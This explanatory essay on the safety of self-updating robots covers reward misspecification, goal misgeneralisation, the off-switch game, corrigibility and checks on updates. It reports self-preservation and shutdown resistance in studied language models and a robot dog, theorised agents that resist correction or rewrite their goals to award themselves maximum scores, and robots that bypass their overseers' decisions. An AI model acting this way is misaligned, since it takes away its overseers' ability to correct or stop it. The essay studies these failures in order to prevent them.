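Suppose `too_close` is 1 if the gripper comes within 30 centimetres of the person's chest, and 0 otherwise. A route behind the chair takes 9 seconds and scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. A route past the person's face takes 6 seconds and stays 35 centimetres from their chest, so it avoids the penalty and scores 10 − 3 = 7. The arm learns to swing hot coffee past the person's face despite the penalty for coming too close.

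An inspector who read only the formula could easily miss this mistake. They would also need to check how the software measures each quantity and watch what a robot trained on the reward does. Eureka's loop might not catch the mistake either, because it can only improve the code according to its performance measure. If that measure counts deliveries but leaves out faces, another round of revision may make the problem worse.

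Someone outside the loop should therefore choose the final test. Jiang's framework evaluates systems on tasks they cannot select, so they cannot raise their scores by choosing easier goals. This would not correct a bad reward, but it would make the consequences easier to see.

### Telling a changed goal from a forgotten safeguard

Suppose the arm used to keep clear of the seated person and now passes too close. Its objective may have changed to give less weight to the person's space. It may have forgotten how to take the wider route, or lost the safeguard that made it do so. Or the arm may be unchanged and applying what it learned earlier to a new situation.

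Researchers call this last possibility goal misgeneralisation. A system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training but not in other situations. For example, if the person always sat in the same chair during training, the arm may have learned to avoid the chair instead of the person. The mistake becomes visible only when the person moves to the sofa.

Training a neural network on new tasks can overwrite what it learned before, a well-known problem called forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the loss of language models' safety guardrails as forgetting and proposes a way to better preserve them during later training. Shao and colleagues describe SEAgent's loss of caution in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an update can improve a robot's overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour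 that it needs for safety.

Engineers can test these explanations if they have saved a copy of the old version. They can run each version in the old and new conditions, with a dummy in place of the person.

| Test | Changed objective | Forgotten skill or safeguard | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, new conditions | Keeps clear | Keeps clear | Passes too close |
| New version, old conditions | Passes too close | Passes too close | Keeps clear |

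These two tests identify misgeneralisation but don't separate a changed objective from forgetting. To do that, engineers could vary how much time the wide route adds. Suppose the old version took the wide route to keep clear of the person when it added up to four seconds. If the new version takes it when it adds one second but not two, it still has the skill and the safeguard but gives the person's space less weight. If it handles the wide route badly even when that route is the fastest, it has lost the skill. If it moves well but always takes the faster route, however little time it saves, it may have lost the safeguard, or its weight on the person's space may have fallen to zero. Engineers can't tell which from behaviour alone and would have to look inside the system, for instance to check whether its software still detects the person.

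They could also put the old parts back one at a time. If the arm keeps clear again when its stored memories are switched off, the memories caused the change, not forgetting in the network. Shao and colleagues' feedback experiment fits this pattern, because the models made the unsafe choices only when they had the memory.

Any such test must also check that the robot could do the task. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) show why in *HazardArena*. They built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movements, but only one task in each pair is safe. For example, the robot puts a plug-shaped object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained robot models on only the safe versions, then tested them on both. In simulation, as the models got better at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the hazardous ones.

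The same problem appeared on a physical robot arm. After training on safe tasks alone, it completed 46.0 per cent of safe trials and 39.6 per cent of hazardous ones. In a handover task that used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, the figures were 89 and 82 per cent. This is the closest physical evidence of a robot applying its skills in new conditions without the restraint those conditions call for. It is not evidence about self-upgrading, because engineers did the training. It is also not a pure case of goal misgeneralisation, because the arm was following hazardous instructions that nobody had taught it to refuse.

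A robot may fail to finish a hazardous task because it is clumsy, not because it refused, for example if it drops a knife just before handing it to a baby. Such a failure doesn't show that the robot is safe, so Chen and colleagues also recorded whether it reached the point at which harm was almost inevitable. In simulation, one model completed 33 per cent of the hazardous tasks but reached that point in 61 per cent.

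When the researchers added examples of refusals to the training, the physical arm's completion rate on hazardous tasks fell to 0.4 per cent, while its performance on safe tasks hardly changed. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and hazardous versions looked alike. This suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise particular scenes rather than what makes an action dangerous.

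The right fix depends on what went wrong. Restoring an earlier version can undo a changed objective or bring back a forgotten safeguard. It won't help with a robot arm that learned to avoid the chair instead of the person, because the earlier version learned the same thing.

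## Would a self-upgrading robot protect its goal from change and itself from being switched off?

Retraining a robot, restoring an earlier version and switching it off all depend on the robot not interfering. None of the robots described so far would interfere, because none predicts how a change to its software would affect its future work. A self-upgrading robot might make such predictions to choose between updates. Whether it would then protect its goal is a theoretical question, separate from unplanned drift, and depends on how the robot scores possible futures.

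### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any efficient system with a goal would tend to protect that goal from change. A robot whose goal is to deliver cups should expect to deliver fewer of them if it is given a different goal, so a change is nearly always a loss by the standard of its present goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists three other tendencies that Omohundro derived in the same way: becoming more efficient, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. None of them requires a survival instinct. For example, a chess program that aims only to win has a reason to keep running until the game ends, because it can't win if somebody turns it off.

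Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some agents. At every step in their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will have at the next step. (A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes, like the reward functions described earlier.) The agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, which overstates what a real robot could do. The result depends on which utility function scores the future:

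```
by the future function:   Σ γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(events up to step k)
by the present function:  Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(events up to step k)
```

The sum runs over every step k from the present step, t, onward, and γ makes later steps count for less. The formulas differ only in the subscript of u. An agent that uses the upper formula scores each step with whatever function it will have by then, while one that uses the lower formula scores every step with the function it has today.

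A hypothetical robot arm has a utility function that counts the cups it delivers in a day. If it keeps this function, it would deliver 8 cups. If it replaces the function with one that always reports 100, it would deliver none. If it accepts a correction from its owner, who finds 8 cups a nuisance and wants it to count only the cups they asked for, it would deliver 3.

| Option | Cups delivered | Score by the present function | Score by the function it would then have |
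|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the goal to report 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Accept the owner's correction | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An arm that scores its options by its future function rewrites its goal, because that option has the highest score in the last column, 100. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "hedonistic" and prove that giving itself the maximum score is always an optimal policy for it. In the worst case, it would then act only to survive and keep collecting that score.

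A "realistic" agent scores its options by its present function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour. A realistic arm refuses to cheat through the rewrite because that option scores 0, while making no change scores 8. It refuses the owner's correction for the same reason, since that scores only 3.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which scores options by its present function but assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now, however it changes itself. An ignorant arm forecasts 8 cups for all three options, so it has no reason to resist the owner, but nothing stops it from accidentally damaging its own goal.

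The realistic arm's two refusals are not equally well supported. Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave it acting optimally by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a weaker version, for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The 2016 paper also remarks that a realistic agent would resist its designers, but it does not prove this, because in its model only the agent can change itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to modify the human process that sets and enforces its goal if that process stands in its way. This is plausible for an agent that plans well enough, but the 2016 theorems do not establish it. They also leave open whether a realistic agent would tamper with its inputs, for example by making a camera register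 cups that nobody received.

Another remark in the paper matters more for robots that learn from people. If learning changes its utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to stop learning, because each correction would make its future self pursue something else. Suppose a robot arm's utility function is "weight 1 on distance, weight 2 on speed". If someone's pushes change those weights, the arm's later behavior will score worse by the original ones, so it has a reason to resist. It has no such reason if its utility function is "whatever this person wants" and the weights are only an estimate of that.

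All of this is theory about ideal planners. The closest experiments tested language models, some of which sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports this behaviour, and Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports it in a model controlling a robot dog. A small replication published by BlueDot supports the view that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that tests in artificial crises cannot yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario.

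### Treating the goal as unknown

The realistic arm refuses the owner's correction because its utility function leaves no doubt that more cups are better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose building in that doubt. They describe a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows:

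```
person's reward = robot's reward = R(situation, person's action, robot's action; θ)
```

The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the person. Its objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to get coffee for itself. For the cup-carrying arm, the owner's correction is evidence that the owner did not want the other five cups, so accepting the correction raises the arm's expected score.

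Bajcsy and colleagues' method of learning from pushes is a simplified version of this idea.

The shared reward also gives people a reason to teach, and the best way to show a robot a task is not always the most efficient way to do it. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that knew nothing about the person's taste beforehand would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 but gains 3.2, because the robot then makes 50 of each.

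*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot cannot become certain of a person's goal by watching a single action if every best action for that goal is also a best action for another, however rational the person is. Suppose someone who wants tea always goes to the left-hand cupboard, while someone who wants coffee goes left or right equally often. If tea and coffee were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person go left raises the probability of tea only to two-thirds. The person would have to do something else, such as speak, to make the robot certain.

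The game is also hard to solve because it involves every situation, every possible goal and everything the robot might infer. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

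*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much it is worth to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer to the person. If it defers, it tells the person what it plans to do and waits for them to allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. If the person always judges correctly, the expected values are:

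```
act:         0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
switch off:  0
defer:       0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0  = 6
```

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops the robot's action only when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The same reasoning shows why free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off.

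The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as information about whether the action is good. If the robot were instead waiting to see whether lightning switched it off, and lightning were equally likely to strike whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be no better on average than choosing the better of two options, acting or switching itself off.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth:

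```
6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 6 − 14e
```

The 8 is the expected loss from harmful actions if the person allowed all of them. Deferring is the best choice as long as the person's error rate, e, is below about 0.43, so even a rather unreliable person is worth asking.

Suppose that after observing this person for some weeks, the robot raises its estimate of the probability that the action is good to 0.95. Acting is then worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Deferring is better only if e is below about 0.095. The table extends the calculation to other probabilities.

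| Probability that the action is good | Best value without deferring | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 (switch off) | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 4 (act) | 8 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 (act) | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 0.02 |

Learning therefore weakens the robot's reason to defer, even when the learning works perfectly, because a robot that knows what someone wants gains little by asking. At 0.99, the robot would bypass anyone who errs more than about twice in a hundred decisions.

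The fixed error rate simplifies the original model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. There, the probability that a person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 5, the person would wrongly stop the +10 action 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the −20 action less than 2 per cent of the time. If the action is good with probability 0.95, deferring to this person is worth about 8.35, slightly less than the 8.5 for acting. The robot would therefore bypass the person because they stop too many good actions, even though they catch almost every harmful one.

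A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler turn it off. But the robot uses the same calculation to decide whether to obey an adult, based on its own estimates of how likely it is to be right and how often the person errs. If either estimate is too high, the robot will stop deferring to the person too soon.

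Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. But some uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) used a different model, in which a person of limited rationality sends the system messages about their preferences, and also found that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

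The original game also covers only one decision and gives the robot no other way to learn about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, use that source, and then decide.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that a robot may do best to act without giving a person the chance to switch it off, even when the person is perfectly rational and the robot fully shares their interests.

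In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Person's system | Running the old code | Running the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
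| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. Refusing is worth 0, so the overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The four outcomes are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75.

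Here the assistant has no goal of its own to protect. It bypasses the person because asking about the old code would leave its own knowledge unused. Garber and colleagues also show that some obvious remedies can backfire. Giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the best policy defer less often. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss.

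A self-upgrading robot could widen this gap in knowledge with every update. An arm with a new skill and months of stored experience may make a movement for good reasons that its owner cannot assess. This suggests another benefit of exchanges like those van den Bosch and colleagues designed, because a robot that can explain what it knows has less reason to act without permission.

### When the robot's model is wrong

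In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders, infers the person's reward weights from them and does whatever it estimates is best. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, this robot eventually earns more reward for them than a robot that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

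That advantage depends on the robot having the right list of features. In simulations, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and the person was sometimes better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still eventually learned the right behaviour.

A version of one of their examples shows why missing features are so harmful. Suppose an arm can carry a cup low, at medium height or high, and its only feature is height. A positive weight on height makes high best, a negative weight makes low best, and no value of the weight makes medium better than both. An owner who orders medium height may therefore never get it, however often they repeat the order, because the arm can only interpret the order as a mistake.

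Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, it also checks whether it would have obeyed if it had learned from that order alone. A robot with a complete list of features should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying after the trial ends. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. A robot arm could combine this with Bobu and colleagues' confidence estimate by yielding to a push it cannot explain without changing its weights.

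Even a robot with the right features may have a mistake in its code. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54. Both values that a faulty robot considers possible, 2 and 54, are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says and ignores an instruction to shut down.

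The faulty robot causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. This is more than the person could gain from a working robot, so they would be better off without one. The proofs from the off-switch game do not apply here, because they assume that the robot's reward function and starting probabilities are correct.

A hard-coded stop, which the robot obeys without calculating whether it should, restores an expected gain of 0.9. The person orders the safe action, which a working robot performs, and shuts down any robot that does something else. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button has no effect, it does, and the expected loss returns.

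Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases in which everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on the robot having the right beliefs about what people want. This is easier with a robot arm than with a program that can copy itself, because a switch can cut the power to the arm's motors without involving its software. Even so, a mobile robot could stay out of reach, and an arm that loses power might drop hot coffee on someone.

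### Designing a robot to accept correction

In a 2015 paper, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether a robot could have a goal that leaves it willing to accept correction, even if that goal is wrong. They called such a system corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition of a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates their conditions:

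- The system shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- Any new systems it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The condition about new systems is especially important for a self-upgrading robot, because each update creates a version that must also accept correction.

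One approach, called utility indifference, compensates the robot for shutting down. An arm that expects to deliver 8 cups would score 8 if someone switched it off, so it would have no reason to resist. The compensation has to be exact. Carey shows that a robot with a large enough reward for shutdown will shut down even when it is working properly. Even with exact compensation, an arm that could gain 0.1 by using the parts of its off button for something else would take the button apart, because 8.1 is more than 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result as showing that this approach can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

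*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a formal method that improves on earlier work by converting any goal into one that accepts updates. The method reportedly meets all of the listed conditions except the one about new systems, for which it needs an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* acknowledges that its approach still depends on learning accurate measures of the behaviour it is meant to secure. A robot with a sound design could therefore obstruct people if it never learned from its training data to recognise obstruction.

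A robot could also meet every condition on the list and still become impossible to teach. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself to do well on a narrow measure may discard concepts it needs to understand later corrections. Suppose a robot arm updates itself and removes its ability to detect when a person leans away, because that ability has no effect on deliveries. The arm will still stop when someone presses the button, but when people push it away to get more space, it will treat the pushes as noise. This arm would have removed the feature on its own, whereas the designers of Bobu and colleagues' arm had left one out. The argument is theoretical and has not been validated on deployed systems, but if it is right, someone should check whether a robot can still learn as well as whether it still obeys.

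Safe interruptibility, which Orseau and Armstrong introduced in 2016, addresses a narrower problem. If someone stops an arm whenever it takes a certain route, the arm may learn to avoid that route, or to avoid the person, merely because interruptions reduce its reward. Some learning methods avoid this. One is Q-learning, which in simplified form updates its estimate of an action like this:

```
value of an action ← reward now + γ · value of the best next action
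```

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if somebody prevents the robot from taking it. An interruption therefore changes what the robot does without teaching it that the earlier action was worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that such methods can learn the best policy as if nobody had interfered, provided that there are limits on how often people interrupt. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning in effect does not account for the possibility that anyone will change its policy. This prevents the robot from learning to avoid interruptions, but it would not restrain a robot that can plan ahead and understands what the off switch does.

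Safe interruptibility also conflicts with learning from people. It is designed to keep interruptions from affecting what the robot learns, whereas in the off-switch game the robot treats an interruption as evidence of what the person wants. Which approach is right depends on why the person intervened. The arm should keep its distance next time if they stopped it because it came too close, but it should learn nothing if they stopped it because the doorbell rang. The arm can't tell which happened from the stop alone, so it would be sensible to give people separate controls for "stop" and "don't do that again".

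### When should a robot refuse?

A robot that accepts every correction from anyone would also be dangerous. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who accidentally switches on manual driving.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses as a model guide dogs that trainers have taught to refuse a command to walk forward if a car is coming. Mirsky describes a robot's decision to disobey in five steps, taken from earlier work with Peter Stone. The robot has standing objectives, such as keeping the person safe. It works out what the person wants now, infers how they plan to get it, and checks whether the plan is consistent with both its standing objectives and what the person wants. If not, the robot can suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary,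 override the command.

Often it is enough for a robot to suggest an alternative. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot can decline but offer to bring a dolly. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a harder case, in which a care-home resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room. Handing it over might lead to an injury, but refusing might deny the resident an ordinary part of a meal because of a diagnosis, and the same work says that a care robot should respect people's autonomy. A robot that has learned from this resident's habits may know more about the risk than a new member of staff, but it is not obvious that the robot should make the decision.

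Justified refusal can be hard to tell apart from goal protection. The arm that rejects its owner's correction and the guide robot that refuses to cross the road both override a person because of an objective they already have. The guide robot's refusal is easier to accept because the person agreed to that objective beforehand, and because the robot is refusing to move. A person can find another way to do a task that a robot refuses, but has lost control of a robot that refuses to stop.

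A reasonable default is therefore to let robots refuse orders to act but not orders to stop. There are exceptions, such as when a robot is halfway through lifting a patient out of bed. Designers could define a safe way for it to stop, such as lowering the patient first, instead of letting it decide whether to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows exceptions by requiring only that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing such requests, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. The requirement gives people little protection if the robot can reinterpret the specified circumstances, so much depends on who specifies them.

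Someone must also be able to overrule a robot's refusal, even without a legal duty to keep machines correctable. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes a chain of command through which the user can override the machine's objection. Mirsky recommends clear limits on what a robot may do on its own and says that human designers should keep ultimate control. Some of Mirsky's examples go beyond refusal, such as a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosive materials during a fire. Mirsky also warns that people could get round a robot's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey.

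A self-upgrading robot should not be able to update its rules about when to refuse. Otherwise, it could learn to refuse more often because a few refusals earned high ratings, much as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent learned to offer refunds.

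## What should be checked before a robot may keep a change to itself?

A robot that never resists shutdown can still store a change that nobody wanted. In the made-up example of an arm that learned from three pushes, the person only wanted the cup carried lower, but the third update left the arm preferring to pass close to the person. An off switch would not have helped, because nobody would have known to use it. The best time to catch such a mistake is before the arm starts using the update.

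Nguyen and colleagues propose that every update pass four tests in turn, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The tests are a limit on the update's size, a trial in simulation, a comparison on a protected list of safety skills, and a check against what operators and users intend. People would also be able to pause all updating, restore an earlier version and lock parts of the software, which together form what they call a human envelope around the tests. The scheme organises separate lines of research and does not describe a working robot.

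### A limit on the size of each update

People can notice and undo a small change more easily than a large one. A limit on the size of changes catches a retraining run that alters half of a robot's behaviour overnight. Nguyen and colleagues would also lower the limit when the robot is more uncertain. After a technician replaces a gripper, for example, the robot's predictions about grasping are unreliable, so it would be allowed to correct its grip only slightly until a few more episodes have confirmed the correction. This depends on a sound estimate of uncertainty, because a robot that is confidently wrong will be allowed the largest changes.

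Some robots already train under related limits. The CBF-RL method restricts how far a policy can depart from a reference policy, and a Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles. The RLT add-on for robot arms limits how much it can adjust each movement. Engineers ran the training in both cases.

A limit on the size of each update misses slow drift. The cup-carrying arm's three updates are equally large, so any limit that allows the first also allows the third. Cutting the limit to a tenth would only spread the same change over thirty updates. A second limit, measured from the last version that a person approved, would catch the drift because it applies to the total change since then.

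### A trial before the update takes effect

The next test runs the new version in a physics simulator or a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the results of an action. This catches falls, collisions and spills before they can hurt anyone, but it misses whatever the simulator gets wrong, including errors from an outdated model of the robot's body. Engineers already use simulators and world models to train and evaluate robot policies, but that is different from requiring every update a robot makes to itself to pass such a test.

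The result also depends on what counts as a failure. On the route close to the person, the arm touches nobody and spills nothing, so the third update passes a test that checks only for contact and spills. If the simulator scored routes by the arm's new reward weights, it would record an improvement, because those weights give that route a higher score. The test needs a measure that the update cannot alter, such as the smallest gap between the gripper and the person.

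*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a prototype that adds a stage between simulation and service. After tests in an isolated environment, the new version runs in "shadow", receiving live data and proposing actions while the old version still controls the robot. A week of this would show that the arm's new version chooses the near route whenever someone sits at the table. It could not show that the person leans away, because the arm never makes the movements they would be reacting to.

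### Skills that no update may weaken

Updates could erase rarely used safety skills, such as stopping when a child grabs the cup. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues want a protected list of safety metrics that no update may worsen. They call this requirement monotonicity, and they know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it.

This test should stop the third update. Suppose the list includes distance from the seated person, which engineers measure on a fixed set of test carries. The old version takes the clear route and scores 0.7, while the new one takes the near route and scores 0.3. The table covers all three updates, with made-up limits.

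| Test | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the previous version, limit 0.6 | 0.54, passes | 0.54, passes | 0.54, passes |
| Change from the last approved version, limit 1.2 | 0.54, passes | 1.08, passes | 1.62, fails |
| Contact or spills in simulation | None, passes | None, passes | None, passes |
| Distance score, minimum 0.7 | 0.7, passes | 0.7, passes | 0.3, fails |
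| Lead of the clear route over the near one | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The last row would have given the earliest warning, though it is not a pass-or-fail test. The clear route's lead was 0.20 before the first push and shrank with every update, but the arm's behaviour changed only at the third. Engineers who record the margin by which a robot favours the right choice can act before its behaviour goes wrong. This margin is easy to record when the robot gives each route a score that engineers can read, and harder when a neural network produces the movements directly.

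A protected list can also fail if each version is compared only with the previous one. Measurements are noisy, so the test must tolerate small losses. If it allows a loss of 5 per cent each time, the distance score can fall from 0.7 to below 0.3 in 17 updates, all of which pass. Comparing each version with the best one so far prevents this.

The list also protects only what somebody thought to put on it. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, describe a way for people and software to look for hazards together. The team lists what could happen in a setting, challenges the assumptions behind each action, and answers probing questions about what its model leaves out. They tried this in settings ranging from a lunar habitat to a house with children and pets. For one setting, a Mars research station, they tested the resulting models on 200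 planning tasks, and the gains levelled off after about six rounds. That may mean only that the team had run out of ideas, and Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of unknown hazards. They also argue that software cannot completely take over answering the probing questions, because that requires ethical judgement.

A strict list can block changes that people want. Someone whose reach has become shorter may need the robot's arm to come closer, but a rule against any reduction in distance would reject that update. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a robot must forget some outdated knowledge, but they consider how to do this without losing safety skills an unsolved problem. Until researchers solve it, a person has to be able to amend the list.

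### A check against what people intended

The fourth test compares the update with what operators and users intend, because an update can be safe and competent but still unwanted, for example if the arm starts clearing away half-full cups. Nguyen and colleagues consider this test especially important for robots that write their own rewards, since no person may have examined those objectives. They connect it with research on training AI models from human feedback, but they do not name a robot that applies the test to its rewritten objectives.

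For the third update, the arm could show the person both routes and ask which they prefer. In a related method, a robot chooses the comparison from which it will learn the most about someone's preferences. Each answer provides at most one bit, but that is enough here because the person who wanted only a lower cup will pick the clear route.

This test has to use evidence independent of the evidence behind the update. If a program infers the person's wishes from the same three pushes, it will approve the change, because each push brought the arm closer to the person. Asking people directly also has limits. They may approve a route on a screen and dislike it at the table, they tend to trust robots too much, and they cannot know whether a retrained network has become slower to respond to touch.

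### Pausing, restoring and locking

The human envelope is the only one of the five layers that still works after the robot has adopted an update. It can also prevent some updates, because engineers can lock components such as a proven walking controller or a safety rule. In the cup-carrying arm, they could lock a minimum for the weight on distance from the person. The minimum would have to be above zero, because at zero the arm would have no preference between the two routes. A minimum of 0.3 would have stopped the second update.

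The tests should also be locked so that the robot's own learning cannot change them. In Nguyen and colleagues' framework, a slower process adjusts the update mechanism from experience. If that process could also change the size limit or the protected list, it might respond to repeated failures by loosening the tests instead of improving the updates.

Undoing a bad change can take more than restoring an earlier version. Suppose someone notices a month later that the arm passes too close. If they restore the version from just before the third update, one more push would cause the same mistake. If they restore the original, the arm loses what it learned about height. An engineer with a log of every update can see that the weight on distance began to fall with the first push, undo only the changes to that weight, and keep the rest.

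Nguyen and colleagues find no agreed way to audit such changes after they are made. An audit needs at least a record of what changed and how the change affected the robot. For the arm, the record should also include the pushes that led to each update, the test results, the body model in use at the time and who approved the update. Such a record will be more informative for changes to a setting, a piece of code or a removable add-on than for changes to the main network.

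An old version may also no longer fit the robot, for instance if the gripper has been replaced. *Governed Capability Evolution* therefore includes a check before activation that rollback, emergency stops and other fallbacks will still work afterwards. Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to recover as a separate part of safety because a robot's physical actions are typically irreversible.

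### How many trials are enough?

A clean test record means little if the tests were few. If an arm fails with probability p on each carry, the probability of no failures in n independent carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5 per cent. Solving for the boundary gives a simple rule:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05   gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

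That target is not extreme. If an arm carries 20 cups of hot coffee a day and spills one on someone once in 10,000 carries, it would have an accident about every 500 days. A thousand homes with one such arm each would have two accidents a day on average.

At one minute per carry, 30,000 physical trials take about three weeks of continuous running. The result applies only to the version tested, so an arm that updates itself every night would need about 21 copies running round the clock to test each version before the next update. The same rule applies to published results. Nguyen and colleagues mention a G1 humanoid that crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide twenty times without failure, which is impressive but consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

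Simulation removes the shortage of trials. GaussGym, a simulator that Nguyen and colleagues describe, runs more than 100,000 steps a second. If a simulated carry took 500 steps and ran at that speed, 30,000 carries would take two and a half minutes. But they would measure the failure rate in the simulator, and if the body model is outdated, every run shares its errors, so the runs are not independent evidence about the real arm.

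Frequent updates raise the chance that a version that fails too often will pass testing by luck. A version that fails once in 10,000 carries has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If a robot proposes twenty such versions and keeps whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Testers would have to count every proposal, including those rejected, and require more trials as the number grows.

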